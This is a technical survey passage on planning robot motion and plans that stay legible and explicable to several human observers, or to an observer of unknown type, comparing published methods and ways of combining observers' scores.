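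The *weight on M0* is hard to get by asking people. Even a tiny value changed which route was more legible in the office example, and few people could say whether their doubt about their own list was one in a hundred or one in a thousand. The designer can instead offer "none of these" as an answer to the clips, and choose the weight that makes the model's belief in M0 rise where people pick that answer. This also separates errors in M0 from errors in β, because an observer with a low β stays undecided among the listed goals, while one who has turned to M0 doubts the whole list. The planner chooses detours that baffle people if the weight is too low, and keeps to the conventional route even when it leaves the goal unclear if the weight is too high.

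The *sensor model* comes mostly from geometry: where the person sits, which way she faces and what blocks her view. An error here can make careful work on the other four entries useless, since Mary learns nothing from a clear movement she can't see.

### Learning expectations from people's ratings

A Boltzmann observer expects an agent to act efficiently, but in many tasks people also expect it to follow customs, and they may not know how efficient its actions are. Two groups at Arizona State University therefore used people's judgments of plans to learn what they expect.

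Zhang and colleagues look for the plan that minimizes

cost(plan) + α · distance(plan, expected plan)

where α sets how much cost the agent should accept to come closer to what the person expects. Because they can't observe the expected plan, they estimate the distance from people's task labels, and a plan's explicability is the share of its actions that have one. To predict the labels for new plans, they trained a conditional random field, a statistical model that labels the items in a sequence while taking neighboring labels into account. Its inputs are the action and the state of the world after it.

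The researchers tested this with a robot that stacks blocks. Some blocks are heavy and take more effort to lift, but people can't tell them apart from the light ones, so the robot's least-effort plan can look roundabout. The training set had 23 problems with towers three blocks high, which the researchers expanded to about 15,000 samples by swapping the names of the blocks. The test used eight new problems with towers of three to five blocks. Thirteen people watched videos of two plans for each problem, one from a planner that only minimized effort and one from a planner that also used the predicted labels. The viewers found a task for 77.8 percent of the actions in the least-effort plans and 97.3 percent in the plans that used labels. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated the least-effort plans 6.92 overall and the others 9.65.

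The difference is large, but the researchers chose test problems in which the most efficient plan was likely to look odd. In the training set, the most efficient plan was less explicable than another plan in only 4 of the 23 problems, so the average gain in ordinary use would probably be much smaller. The only label was "building tower", so people were judging whether an action helped at all. Their answers are useful for estimating M0, but they can't show which of several goals a person would infer. In a separate simulation with a rover, the predicted scores were generally between 50 and 150 percent of the true ones, which is probably accurate enough to reject a very strange plan but not to choose between two similar ones.

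Kulkarni, Zha and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, write down the person's model explicitly and learn how people's judgments change as a plan departs from it. They compute the plans that the person should expect, find the one nearest to the robot's plan and measure three distances between the two. The action distance is

1 − (number of actions in both plans) / (number of actions in either plan)

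where repeated actions count once. The second distance compares causal links, in which one action brings about a condition that the next one needs. The third compares the states that the two plans pass through, step by step. A regression then predicts people's scores from the three distances.

One example shows why a single distance between plans isn't enough. A car that moves into the next lane and then turns on its signal performs the same actions as one that signals first, so the action distance between the two plans is zero. But people find only the plan that signals first explicable. The distance between states isn't zero, because the first car is already moving sideways while its signal is still off.

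Twenty licensed drivers judged 40 plans for the simulated car, four drivers to a plan, which gave 159 samples. They also answered eight questions about how such a car should behave, and the researchers turned the majority answers into rules. For example, 16 of the 20 thought the car should keep to the center of its lane unless it was changing lanes, so in the person's model the car can't accelerate while moving sideways.

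The best regression, a random forest, accounted for 90 percent of the variation in people's scores for the car (R² = 0.90). In a second domain, a robot that delivers drinks and electronic devices, it accounted for 75 percent with only 40 samples. A linear regression accounted for 54 percent for the car and 31 percent for the robot. Kulkarni and colleagues report these figures as goodness of fit and don't report testing the regression on ratings it hadn't been fitted to. A random forest can fit a lot of noise in samples this small, so the figures probably overstate how well it would predict new ratings.

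The tests with new problems are better evidence. Ten people judged plans for 13 new car problems, and the explicable plan got a higher average score than the lowest-cost plan in all 13. The explicable plan had a higher cost in seven of them. Nine people judged eight new delivery problems and again gave the explicable plans higher scores. In the delivery problems, the lowest-cost plan put a drink and a device on the same tray, while the explicable plan used separate trips so that a spill couldn't ruin the device.

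The answers that Kulkarni and colleagues left out may be the most interesting ones for planning with several observers. Two of the eight questions divided the 20 drivers almost evenly, and the researchers dropped both because there was no clear expectation to model. On one of them, 11 drivers didn't think the car should signal automatically when it starts to swerve from the center of its lane. Instead of dropping that question, a designer could make two observer models, one for each answer, weighted 0.55 and 0.45. A sizable minority can remain even when there is a clear majority, as when five of the 20 drivers disagreed with the others about what the car should do at a four-way stop. These suggestions are inferences from the published tallies and go beyond what the researchers did with them.

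Neither method provides a complete observer model. Both score how explicable a plan is, but a planner for legibility also needs the probability of the behavior under each candidate explanation. The explicit model of Kulkarni and colleagues could serve as one candidate, because a planner can compute costs from it and apply β. The conditional random field maps actions directly to labels, so it contains no costs to which β could be applied.

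Collecting ratings takes time, so a designer might have a language model rate the plans instead. A vision-language model, which also takes images, could be given only the frames visible from Mary's seat. The designer would still have to compare the model's ratings with people's, on plans that weren't used to set it up. Agreement with the average person wouldn't be enough for several observers, because a model that always gave the majority answer about swerving would be wrong about 9 of the 20 drivers. The model should also give the same answer when the description changes in a way that no person would care about. Without such checks, it is probably best used to discard bad plans before a study with people. This advice is again an inference from what planning for several observers requires.

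### What the observer perceives

Chakraborti and colleagues describe a sensor model as a function that takes the agent's action and state and returns what the observer perceives. In the simplest case, it returns the action itself. Researchers have used at least four kinds of sensor model in which the observer perceives less, and the later ones represent the observer's view in more detail.

**Hidden actions, visible states.** For an observer who sees only positions, as in the maze, the likelihood becomes

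P(s′ | s, θ) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) · P(a | s, θ)

The sum runs over the actions a, and T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. In an invented example, an observer expects the robot to steer left with a probability of 0.8 if its goal is A and 0.2 if its goal is B. The floor is slippery, and one time in ten the robot slides the opposite way. If she initially considers A and B equally likely and sees the robot steer left, her belief in A rises to 0.80. If she sees only that it ended up on the left, her belief rises to 0.74. Seeing only the result therefore loses a little information here, and it loses none when every action has one certain result that no other action shares. A designer who ignores the difference between seeing actions and seeing results will therefore do little harm if the robot moves reliably.

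**Actions that share an observation.** Someone in the next room may hear a cupboard open without knowing whether the robot is fetching a cup or a plate. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati proposed a planner for this situation in 2019. As Yammanuru and colleagues describe it, the observer knows the possible goals but receives only the observations that actions produce, and several actions can produce the same one. When the observer is cooperative, the planner looks for actions whose observations are consistent with at most j goals. If j is 1, the sequence of observations must fit only the true goal.

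Chakraborti and colleagues explain that, for predictability, the same planner looks for observations that fit at least m plans, all similar to one another. The observer then can't tell exactly which plan the robot is following, but whichever she guesses will be nearly right. Both conditions count possibilities without weighting them by likelihood, so a far-fetched goal counts as much as an obvious one. The designer therefore doesn't need to know the observer's prior, which is useful when the observer is a stranger. But the planner may put a lot of effort into excluding a goal that the observer would never have considered.

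**A viewpoint.** Someone who watches a robot from the side sees its movement as a flat image and can hardly tell how far away the hand is. Nikolaidis and colleagues handle this by projecting the trajectory and the goals onto the observer's view plane and calculating the cost there:

P(ξ | G) ∝ exp(−C(T(ξ)))

Here ξ is the trajectory, G is the goal and T is the projection. The observer in this model expects a movement that looks direct in the image, whether or not it is direct in space.

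In one example, a robot reaches for the right-hand one of two bottles. Swinging the arm farther to the right makes the goal clear to someone sitting opposite. For someone beside the robot, the swing runs mostly along her line of sight, so she barely notices it. The farther bottle appears higher in her view, so the planner makes the arm rise instead. The two movements have the same trajectory cost, but the rising one is less legible to an observer who knows the arm's exact position in space.

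They also model occlusion, which divides the movement into three parts. Before the robot goes behind an obstacle, the observer infers its goal in the usual way. While it is hidden, she knows how long it has been out of sight and considers all the places it could have reached by then, so her belief can keep changing. In their example, her belief in the true goal keeps rising because the robot was last seen heading toward it, though more slowly than if she could see everything. Once the robot reappears, she considers all the paths it might have taken behind the obstacle. The costs of these paths are the same whichever goal the robot has, so they cancel out, and the path it actually took while hidden has no effect on her belief.

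Exaggerated motion doesn't help observers who can't see it, so the robot goes fairly straight behind the obstacle. It uses the effort saved there to exaggerate more where it is visible, keeping the total effort the same.

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested both models online by stopping videos at three points and asking people which goal the robot had. In the occlusion test, which had 94 usable responses, the obstacle had a small window. The planner that accounted for the occlusion sent the robot past the window, and the other planner did not. The combined score for accuracy and confidence was significantly higher with the occlusion-aware planner (p = 0.010). The difference came mainly from the second stop and almost vanished once the robot had reappeared, as the model predicts. The viewpoint test had 196 usable responses and a weaker result (p = 0.040).

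Nikolaidis and colleagues then repeated the comparison with a simulated robot arm and two viewpoints. People named the right goal 20 percent of the time when the planner ignored their viewpoint, and still only 44 percent when it used it. From some positions, no arm movement may be clear enough, so they suggest moving the robot's head and torso as well. Their model also leaves out cues, such as shadows and the angle of the robot's base, that help people in a real room judge depth.

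**A field of view.** In a restaurant, a guest may have her back to most of the robot's route. Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni, in *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation* (2022), give each point p on the route a visibility for observer O:

V(O, p) = max(1 − |θ(O, p)| / (½ · θ_FOV), 0)

θ(O, p) is the angle between the direction of her gaze and the direction from her to the point. θ_FOV is the width of her field of view, which they set at 120 degrees to include peripheral vision. Visibility is 1 straight ahead, 0.5 at 30 degrees to either side, and 0 at 60 degrees and beyond.

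The legibility of a path is then

L(O, ξ) = (1/T) ∫ P(G | ξₜ) · V(O, ξₜ) dt

where T is the duration of the path, ξₜ is the robot's position at time t and G is its true goal. The usual extra weight on early moments is gone, since clear movement at the start is wasted on someone who can't see it.

The belief P(G | ξₜ) also differs from the one in earlier formulas. It depends on how much passing through the robot's current position adds to the trip from the start to each goal, regardless of the route the robot took to get there. Suppose, for illustration, that the position adds 1 unit to the trip to Mary's table and 3 units to the trip to another table. The belief in Mary's table is then 0.88, and if the robot is at 30 degrees to her gaze, that moment contributes 0.44. Taylor and colleagues leave out the earlier route because someone who has just caught sight of the robot doesn't know it. But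 if a guest has watched from the beginning, the formula does not use all the evidence she has.

Researchers computed paths for five guests facing different ways around one table, with the robot going either to that table or to another. For the guest who saw least, a path planned without regard to anyone's view was in sight 25 percent of the time for either destination, while paths planned for her were in sight 44 and 43 percent of the time. For a guest with a better view, the share rose from 41 to 100 percent when the robot was coming to her table. The planner also takes into account how central and how informative each position is, so one guest saw slightly less of the path planned for her to the other table, 66 percent compared with 68. In an online study with 300 people, paths planned for a guest's view helped guests who could see only part of the room.

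The straight-line decline in visibility is a convenient approximation, and the model doesn't account for people turning their heads. The formula may suit a guest absorbed in conversation better than one waiting for her food, who will probably look around more.

### Planning with a partly sighted observer

A visibility weight sets how much each moment counts, but it doesn't represent what the observer believes when she can't see the robot. Lepers and colleagues model that belief in the partially observable OAMDP. They add a set of possible observations, including "none", and an observation function O(o | a, s′), which gives the probability that she perceives o when action a leads to state s′.

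The observer in this model keeps track of where the robot might be as well as which goal it might have. Both are part of the state s, and her belief b over states changes with each observation:

b′(s′) ∝ Σₐ O(o | a, s′) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · π(a | s) · b(s)

π is the policy that she expects the robot to follow. Reading from the right, she starts with the states that the robot could be in, considers what it would do in each of them and where that would lead, and gives more weight to the results that agree with what she perceived. Adding up the states that share a goal gives her belief about the goal.

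Not seeing the robot can change an observer's beliefs about its goal. Suppose a robot heading for A would pass a window with a probability of 0.9 and one heading for B with a probability of 0.3 (invented numbers). If an observer who considers A and B equally likely watches the window and sees nothing pass, the likelihood of that observation is 0.1 under A and 0.7 under B, so her belief in A falls from 0.50 to 0.125. Lepers and colleagues found a similar effect in one of their mazes. The robot's disappearance from a visible cell strengthened the observer's belief in the true goal, because she would have seen the robot if it had turned toward the other goals.

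The planner can track the observer's belief only if it has access to what she has perceived. Lepers and colleagues consider this access realistic mainly when the same transition always produces the same observation. If she sometimes glances away, the robot would need to detect when she does.

They tested the model in simulated mazes where most or some of the cells were hidden. For legibility and action predictability, they added the ordinary task cost to the reward. Without it, the agent in the action predictability maze made itself perfectly predictable by staying out of sight and choosing "down" forever. The observer believed the agent was elsewhere in the maze and correctly guessed "down" every time. The rewards for explicability and state predictability worked without the task cost in these mazes.

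The table compares the observer-aware policy with one that only minimizes the task cost. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Objective | Score, observer-aware | Score, efficient | Task cost, observer-aware | Task cost, efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legibility, left goal | −3.59 | −4.12 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Legibility, middle goal | −3.10 | −3.56 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Legibility, unreliable view | −3.02 | −3.26 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
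| Explicability | −1.05 | −1.51 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Action predictability | −1.61 | −3.41 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| State predictability | −2.46 | −8.40 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

The gain is greatest for state predictability, where the score is roughly the number of wrong guesses. The agent passes through a visible cell early, which shows the observer which way it has gone, even though it must then cross an open room where its moves are harder to guess. It would have less reason to do this if the observer could see everything. Legibility improved less, and sometimes the agent's cost rose considerably, from 0.11 to 0.18 when it headed for the middle goal. All these scores come from the same observer model that the planner used. They show that planning for this observer helps if she matches the model, but no people took part.

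The best route also depends on how reliably the observer sees the agent. In a maze with two routes to the left goal, the agent took the shorter one when the observer always noticed it in visible cells. When the observer noticed it only half the time, the agent took the longer route, which had more visible cells and so more chances to be seen.

### The cost of ignoring the view

Yammanuru and colleagues provide a simple comparison. Their planner assigns each observer a visible region of the floor and scores a path by how strongly she believes in the true goal during the part she can see, giving early moments more weight. The planner can also hide the goal from hostile observers, but this comparison has only one observer, whom the robot is meant to inform.

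| Path | Legibility to the observer |
|---|---|
| Most legible under full view | 0.333 |
| Straight line | 0.440 |
| Planned for her view | 0.452 |

The path that would be clearest to an observer who saw everything curves away from the other goals, and so avoids the region this observer can see. It scores worse than a straight line, which makes no attempt to communicate. Planning for what this observer can see improves on the straight line by only 0.012. Staying in view takes the robot toward the wrong goals in this layout, which offsets some of the benefit of being seen for longer. In this case, a designer who doesn't know what the observer can see would do better to send the robot straight than to plan for an observer who sees everything.

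These are computed scores for one layout, and the difference could be larger or smaller in another. The results also depend on how long the planner runs. Yammanuru and colleagues stopped it after 1,000 rounds of improvement, but they show that the paths become more extreme with more rounds. They do not determine how much time in view is best.

Their score sets a person's belief in the true goal to zero if she never sees the robot, which matters more when there are several observers. A real observer who knows of two equally likely goals and sees nothing would still give the true one a probability of 0.50, unless she could infer something from the robot's absence. Suppose a brief glimpse of the robot would mislead her and lower that probability to 0.10 (an invented figure). The score would then rise from 0 to 0.10, so a planner that maximizes it would choose the misleading glimpse over keeping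 the robot out of sight. The formula of Taylor and colleagues has the same property, since moments out of view add nothing and misleading moments in view add a little.

Giving an unseen moment a score of zero can be reasonable if the person has to know that a robot is coming, such as a guest who must clear a space on the table. If the aim is only to keep her from believing something false, a designer could replace V · P in Taylor and colleagues' formula with V · P + (1 − V) · P₀, where P₀ is her prior for the true goal. This change is a suggestion and not part of their work. It assumes that an unseen moment leaves her belief unchanged, so it still ignores what she might infer from the robot's absence. To account for that, the planner needs the full belief update of Lepers and colleagues.

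## Combining several observers, or several guesses about one, into a single objective

With one observer model for John and another for Mary, a planner can compute two interpretability scores for every plan, but it needs a single number to rank the plans. The simplest way to get one is to multiply each observer's score by a weight, add up the results and subtract the cost of the task:

J(π) = Σ wᵢ · Iᵢ(π) − λ · C(π)

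π is a plan or policy, Iᵢ(π) is its interpretability score for observer i, wᵢ is the observer weight and C(π) is the task cost. The factor λ sets how much interpretability the designer would give up to save one unit of cost. If outcomes vary, Iᵢ and C are expected values. The measure can differ between observers, so the sum could include legibility for John and Mary and predictability for a customer who only wants to walk past.

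When several people are watching, wᵢ is the importance the designer chooses to give person i, and no survey of observers can show that choice to be wrong. For example, Mary might get a higher weight than John if she is holding a hot drink. When one person of unknown type is watching, i indexes the models that might describe her, wᵢ is the probability of each model, and the sum is the planner's expected score. These probabilities must add up to one and be based on evidence, such as the 11 to 9 split among drivers on whether a swerving car should signal.

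Adding scores also assumes that a gain of 0.1 is worth the same for everyone before weighting. This assumption is reasonable if every score is a belief in the true goal. It fails if one score is a probability and another is a count of wrong guesses, like the predictability scores of Lepers and colleagues, because the count can reach 8 or more and would dominate the sum.

Yammanuru and colleagues add up the weighted scores in their limited-view planner without dividing by the number of observers. If a designer subtracts a task cost from that sum, a detour becomes easier to justify as the audience grows. An average would keep the same balance between interpretability and task cost for two people as for twenty. The sum seems right if the detour helps each additional person.

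### Averaging over viewpoints

Faria, Melo and Paiva (2021), in *Understanding Robots*, extended legible motion from one observer to a group. Faria's thesis defines the multi-user legibility of a trajectory ξ for N users as

Leg_MUL(ξ) = (1/N) · Σ Legₙ(ξ)

Legₙ(ξ) is the legibility of trajectory ξ from user n's viewpoint. The planner computes it by projecting the trajectory onto that user's view plane, as Nikolaidis and colleagues did for a single observer.

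The planner then improves the movement in small steps. At each step it finds the change that would help each user most, rotates these changes back into the robot's coordinates and averages them. If swinging to the left would help John most and raising the arm would help Mary most, the robot swings a little to the left and raises its arm a little.

Faria gives every user the same weight so that the movement favors nobody. Faria also argues that a designer who doesn't know which viewpoints are more informative could give the most weight to a poor one. But Legₙ already reflects how much each user can tell from her seat. Even a designer who knew which views were best would still have to decide whose understanding matters most, and having a good view doesn't justify giving a user more weight.

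The formula doesn't guarantee that the movement stays in everyone's field of view, although the thesis also argues that equal weights ensure this. In a made-up example, a movement scores 0.95 for one user and 0 for another who can't see it. Its average, 0.475, is higher than that of a movement that both users see and that scores 0.45 for each.

In simulations that preceded a study with people, Faria compared planning for a group with planning for one observer at a time. Three observers faced a table with three objects on it. The planner computed 12 movements for the whole group, covering each object as the target in different arrangements. For each of these, it also computed one movement for each observer alone, which gave 36 comparisons. The group movement had higher average legibility across the three observers in 25 of them. Several movements planned for one observer left another observer's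 field of view, which never happened with the group movements.

Faria suggests that in the other 11 comparisons one observer had a privileged view, which the average diluted with less favorable ones, but this can't be the whole explanation. The comparison used the same average that the group planner was trying to maximize, and a movement that maximizes the average can't have a lower average than any other movement. More likely, the group planner stopped at a movement that no small change could improve, although a very different movement would have scored higher. This diagnosis is an inference from the formula, and the thesis doesn't test it. If it is right, a simple remedy is to run the group planner from several starting points, including the movements planned for each observer alone, and keep the best result.

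### Three paths for John and Mary

Even the path with the highest average legibility can leave an observer badly informed. Suppose the cafeteria robot can choose among three paths with the same task cost and the following invented legibility scores.

| Path | John | Mary | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.650 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.625 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.625 | 0.30 |

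With equal weights, the planner chooses A. John is then nearly certain of the robot's goal, but Mary gives the true goal a probability of only 0.40. The worst-off objective, which chooses the plan whose lowest score is highest, selects B instead:

J(π) = minᵢ Iᵢ(π) − λ · C(π)

A designer who prefers B might try to get it from the weighted sum by adjusting the weights, but no weights will do it. If John's weight is w and Mary's is 1 − w, the totals are

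A: 0.40 + 0.50w

B: 0.60 + 0.05w

C: 0.95 − 0.65w

B beats A only if w is below about 0.44 and beats C only if w is above 0.50, so no weight makes B the best or even tied for best. A is best when w is above about 0.48, and C is best when w is below that.

A graph makes the reason clear. If John's score is on the horizontal axis and Mary's on the vertical axis, the straight line from A to C passes through 0.63 for Mary at the point where John's score is 0.65. B gives Mary only 0.60 there, so it lies below the line. A weighted sum favors whichever point lies farthest in one fixed direction, and at least one end of the line always lies farther in that direction than a point beneath it. (A robot that chose between A and C at random could reach points on the line on average.)

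If Mary's score for B were 0.64, B would lie just above the line, but only values of w between about 0.47 and 0.49 would select it. Someone who tried weights in steps of 0.1 would miss that range.

The result also depends on how the designer measures legibility. Suppose the scores in the table are beliefs at a single moment and the designer takes their logarithms before averaging, as a reward based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence would. With equal weights, the planner then ranks the paths by the product of the two beliefs, which is 0.36 for A, 0.39 for B and 0.285 for C. B ranks first because the logarithm penalizes a low belief more than it rewards a high one. A designer who wants to give the less informed person some protection, without letting her score alone determine the choice, could use the logarithm or a similar curve.

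### What speaks for each objective

Averaging the observers' scores suits cases where total understanding across observers matters and a misunderstanding does little harm, such as a robot crossing a lobby. However, an average directs effort to the people whose scores are easiest to raise. The robot may need a large detour to slightly improve the score of someone with a poor view, so the planner will tend to neglect that person.

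The *worst-off objective* suits the original cafeteria case better, since a single customer with the wrong idea can cause a collision. No published legibility planner seems to use it, though it is standard in decision theory. A person whom no plan can help much may determine the plan for everyone. If we add an invented third customer, Tom, who sits behind a pillar and whose scores are 0.12 for A, 0.11 for B and 0.13 for C, then C becomes the best plan under the worst-off objective. Compared with B, it raises Tom's score by 0.02 and lowers John's from 0.65 to 0.30.

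The designer can avoid this by measuring how far each person's score falls short of the best score any plan could give them. Tom's shortfall is never more than 0.02. The largest shortfall is 0.55 for A (Mary's), 0.35 for B (also Mary's) and 0.60 for C (John's), so minimizing the largest shortfall selects B again.

For one observer of unknown type, the worst-off objective does not account for how likely each type is. If the designer is 99 percent sure that the observer reads movement as John does, A's expected score is 0.895 and B's is about 0.65, but B still scores higher under the worst-off objective. Choosing B would make sense only if a misunderstanding had very serious consequences or the designer had no real basis for that estimate.

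A designer can also set a *minimum score for everyone* and maximize the weighted sum among the plans that reach it. In the two-person example, a minimum of 0.35 still selects A, a minimum of 0.50 selects B, and no path reaches 0.65. This approach works well when there is a natural level at which people understand enough to do the right thing. Once everyone reaches it, the planner can choose a more efficient plan or help whoever is easiest to help, whereas under the worst-off objective it would keep trying to raise the lowest score.

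The last option is to seek a *high probability of being understood*. The planner adds up the weights of the observers or models whose score reaches a threshold m:

P(understood) = Σ wᵢ, over all i with Iᵢ(π) ≥ m

If the robot faces one person who is equally likely to be of John's type or Mary's, and m is 0.60, this probability is 0.5 for A, 1 for B and 0.5 for C. If m is 0.70, it is still 0.5 for A and C but 0 for B. This small change in the threshold turns B, the compromise, from the best path into the worst, so the designer needs good evidence for the value of m.

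This objective is easier to defend for one person of unknown type than for two people who are both present. Choosing A for one person relies on a guess about her type that may be wrong, whereas choosing A when John and Mary are both there means deciding in advance that Mary won't understand.

Any threshold should apply to a person's belief at the time she has to make a decision, because an average belief of 0.65 over a whole path could mean 0.50 during the first half and 0.80 during the second.

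### Why an average observer is a mistake

All these objectives model each observer separately and then combine the scores. A single model of the average observer may not behave like any of the real observers, though it might seem simpler to plan for.

Suppose two guests share a table, and each will clear a space for a tray once their belief that the robot is coming reaches 0.70. As the robot approaches, the first guest's belief is 0.90 and the second's is 0.30. The merged observer's belief is the average, 0.60, so in the planner's model nobody clears a space, but the first guest is already moving plates into the robot's way. Beliefs of 0.95 and 0.55 produce the opposite error. The merged observer's belief is then 0.75, so it clears a space in the model, although only the first guest would do so.

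The same holds for one guest of unknown type. If her belief is equally likely to be 0.90 or 0.30, she has an even chance of clearing a space, and the average, 0.60, is not her belief in either case.

The mistake is easy to miss because it doesn't affect some objectives. If the score is the belief in the true goal, the average of the two guests' scores and the score of their average belief are both 0.60. With a logarithmic score, the two guests' scores average −0.65, but the merged observer's score is −0.51, so merging makes the plan look better than it is.

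Merging the observers' priors before the robot moves also changes the timing. Suppose every step south in the maze again multiplies the odds on goal A by 1.6. The observer who started with a belief of 0.50 passes 0.70 after two steps, and the one who started at 0.20 passes it after five. A merged observer who starts at 0.35 passes it after four, when the first observer has already acted and the second still isn't ready.

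Averaging viewpoints is even worse. If John and Mary sit on opposite sides of a table, their average viewpoint is in the middle of the table, and a movement that looks clear from there may be clear to neither of them. Sreedharan and colleagues point to work in which an agent chooses a single sequence of observations that has different effects on people with different sensor models. A planner that merges the observers into one can't represent this difference, so it can't use it or guard against it.

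### When the observer's model is unknown

So far, reading the weights as probabilities has only been an interpretation of the formula. Miura and Zilberstein provide a way to derive that interpretation by showing what an OAMDP leaves out of a more general model, the interactive partially observable Markov decision process (interactive POMDP).

In an interactive POMDP, an agent keeps beliefs about other agents as well as about the world. Each interactive state combines a state of the world with a model of the other agent. In the simpler version that Miura and Zilberstein use, the model consists of what the other agent can perceive, what she has perceived and done so far, and how that history leads her to act. They call the rule for what she perceives, together with the rule for how she acts, her frame. They then prove that an interactive POMDP is equivalent to an OAMDP under five assumptions:

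1. The observer is passive, which means that her only available action is to do nothing.
2. The agent knows the observer's frame.
3. The observer sees every state and every action of the agent.
4. The agent sees every state.
5. The belief function B and the reward function R of the OAMDP describe the rewards.

Together, these assumptions let the agent work out exactly what the observer has seen. Only one interactive state is possible at each step, so the agent doesn't need to keep a belief about the observer. Miura and Zilberstein admit that their crosswalk example seems to break the first assumption, since the pedestrian walks across the road. They assume that her movement doesn't depend on what the car does. This isn't strictly true, but they find it reasonable for planning because the car has to adapt to her.

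When the observer is unknown, the designer drops the second assumption and gives the agent several possible models of her, each with a probability pₖ. For a passive observer, the frame specifies little more than what she perceives, so the designer also has to let B differ between models to represent an unknown prior or an unknown β.

If the agent never sees a reaction, nothing it perceives depends on which model is the right one. The probabilities pₖ therefore stay the same from start to finish. Writing bₖ,ₜ for the belief that an observer of type k would hold at time t, the value of a policy is

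V = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · Σₖ pₖ · R(bₖ,ₜ) ] = Σₖ pₖ · Vₖ

Vₖ is the value the policy would have if the agent knew that the observer was of type k. The result is the weighted sum from the beginning of the section, with probabilities as weights. It follows from the assumptions but isn't one of Miura and Zilberstein's theorems. The agent also gains nothing by waiting to learn the observer's type, because no evidence about it will arrive.

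When several people are watching and all their types are unknown, the planner needs only the probability of each type for each person to work out the average score. For the worst-off objective, it also needs to know whether their types are correlated. Suppose two customers are each equally likely to read movement as John does or as Mary does. If they always share a type, perhaps because they sit side by side, the expected lowest score is 0.65 for A and 0.625 for both B and C, so A is best. If their types are independent, the expected lowest score is 0.525 for A, about 0.61 for B and about 0.46 for C, so B is best. A designer who knows only how common each type is can't tell which case applies.

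### Learning the type from reactions

A person who watches a robot may nod, frown, look at the wrong table or ask what it is doing. None of these changes the task, so she is still an observer, but she is no longer passive in the sense of the first assumption. To learn from her, the agent has to give up that assumption as well. If a reaction r follows a history h, the agent can update the probability of each type with Bayes' rule:

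p′ₖ ∝ P(r | k, h) · pₖ

In the example with three paths, if the observer is equally likely to be of John's type or Mary's, the robot's best path without further information is A, with an expected score of 0.65. Knowing the observer's type would raise the expected score to 0.925, because the robot would take A for John's type and score 0.90, or C for Mary's type and score 0.95.

A real reaction is less informative than that. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone of John's type nods at the robot's opening movement with probability 0.8 and someone of Mary's type with probability 0.2. After a nod, the robot takes A and expects a score of 0.80. Without a nod, it takes C and expects 0.82. Both cases are equally likely, so the expected score is 0.81, and the robot gets more than half of the possible gain even from a fairly unreliable cue.

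These figures assume that the reaction comes before the robot has to choose. If it comes later, the robot may do best to hedge first and commit afterwards. Suppose a robot that starts on B can continue along either A or C, but one that starts on A or C cannot switch to the other. Suppose also that each stretch of the route earns the score of the path it belongs to, and that a reaction reveals the observer's type after the first quarter. Starting on B then gives an expected score of 0.85, compared with 0.65 for committing to A from the start. Even if the reaction came only after three quarters of the route, starting on B would give 0.70. Without reactions, B is slightly worse than A on average, so B helps here only because it keeps both options open.

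The robot could also choose its opening movement partly to learn the observer's type from her reaction. If both types would nod at a movement, her reaction reveals nothing about her type, however clear the movement is. A movement that would puzzle only one type reveals more, but it confuses observers of that type, so the planner has to weigh their confusion against the information gained.

Learning doesn't help in the same way when John and Mary are both present. The planner in the three-path example already knows both of their models, but its best average is still 0.65 because they have to watch the same path. It can score 0.925 only when one person is watching.

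The planner also needs a model of how each type of observer reacts, which the designer has to learn from people along with the rest of the observer model. A nod may mean that someone has understood the robot, but it may also mean that she is sure of the wrong goal. If she moves her glass, she changes the task itself, and the planner needs to know how the robot's actions and hers jointly affect the world. Miura and Zilberstein note that models of this kind are much harder to solve. Such models do let the agent consider how people will respond, and decide against being legible when it wouldn't help anyone.

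### Planners for an unknown observer

Very few published papers address planning for an observer whose model the agent doesn't know. *SLOT-V* (2022), which proposes learning an observer model for robot arms from data, reports that the earlier motion planners it reviews all relied on an explicit, hand-written observer model. The partially observable OAMDP of Lepers and colleagues drops the third assumption but keeps the second, so the agent still knows the observer's model.

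Hanni and Zhang (2021), in *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming*, come closest. Theirs appears to be the only planner that averages explicability over a probability distribution of models a person may have of the robot, and there seems to be no counterpart for legibility. For a plan π, they define explicability as

E(π) = Σ P(π ∈ Π_M | M) · b(M)

The sum runs over the possible models M, and b(M) is the probability of each. Π_M is the set of plans that a person with model M would consider, which are those with a cost at most slightly above that of the best plan in that model. The Boltzmann rule gives lower-cost plans in the set a higher probability. The planner then subtracts a weighted task cost, so its objective has the same form as the weighted sum for one unknown observer.

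"Active" means that b changes during the plan. The planner scores each action under the current b, predicts how seeing the action will change the person's model of the robot, and averages the scores over all steps. For example, someone who sees a robot fly will expect it to fly again when that is useful, even if she didn't know beforehand that it could.

Hanni and Zhang illustrate the method with a robot that has to retrieve four objects from a burning building. Its supervisor expects it to take the shortest route. The robot is sensitive to heat, so its most efficient plan avoids a long corridor near the fire but later takes a short passage that is also near the fire. By then the supervisor has worked out that the robot avoids heat, so the choice of the short passage confuses her. The active plan avoids the passage as well. It is slightly less efficient, but she expects the detour.

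The planner updates b from the robot's own actions and never from the person's reactions, so it can't learn who is watching. It also uses b to represent both its own uncertainty about the person's model and the change in her model as she watches. As a result, it can't distinguish one person who considers two models equally likely from an even chance of meeting one of two people who are each certain of a different model. The explicability score is the same in both cases, but they could require different plans if the robot had to predict whether the observer would step in, for the same reason that merging the two guests at the table gave the wrong answer.

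Their computed results give little evidence of how much the method helps. In all four block-stacking problems, the active plan had the same cost as the lowest-cost plan. Its explicability score was higher in only one problem, 0.437 compared with 0.388, and identical in the other three.

A study with 60 people is more informative. Participants followed the schedule of a taxi that had to pick up four guests, and guests who were farther away paid double. The researchers led participants to expect light traffic, but the taxi had correct information that traffic was heavy. Each participant saw one of three schedules, revealed one guest at a time, and estimated the traffic after each guest.

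| Schedule | Payoff | Active explicability score | What people concluded about traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most profitable | 5.2 | 0.123 | Mixed answers |
| Explicable at the start | −2.4 | 0.161 | Light |
| Active explicable | 4.2 | 0.143 | Heavy |

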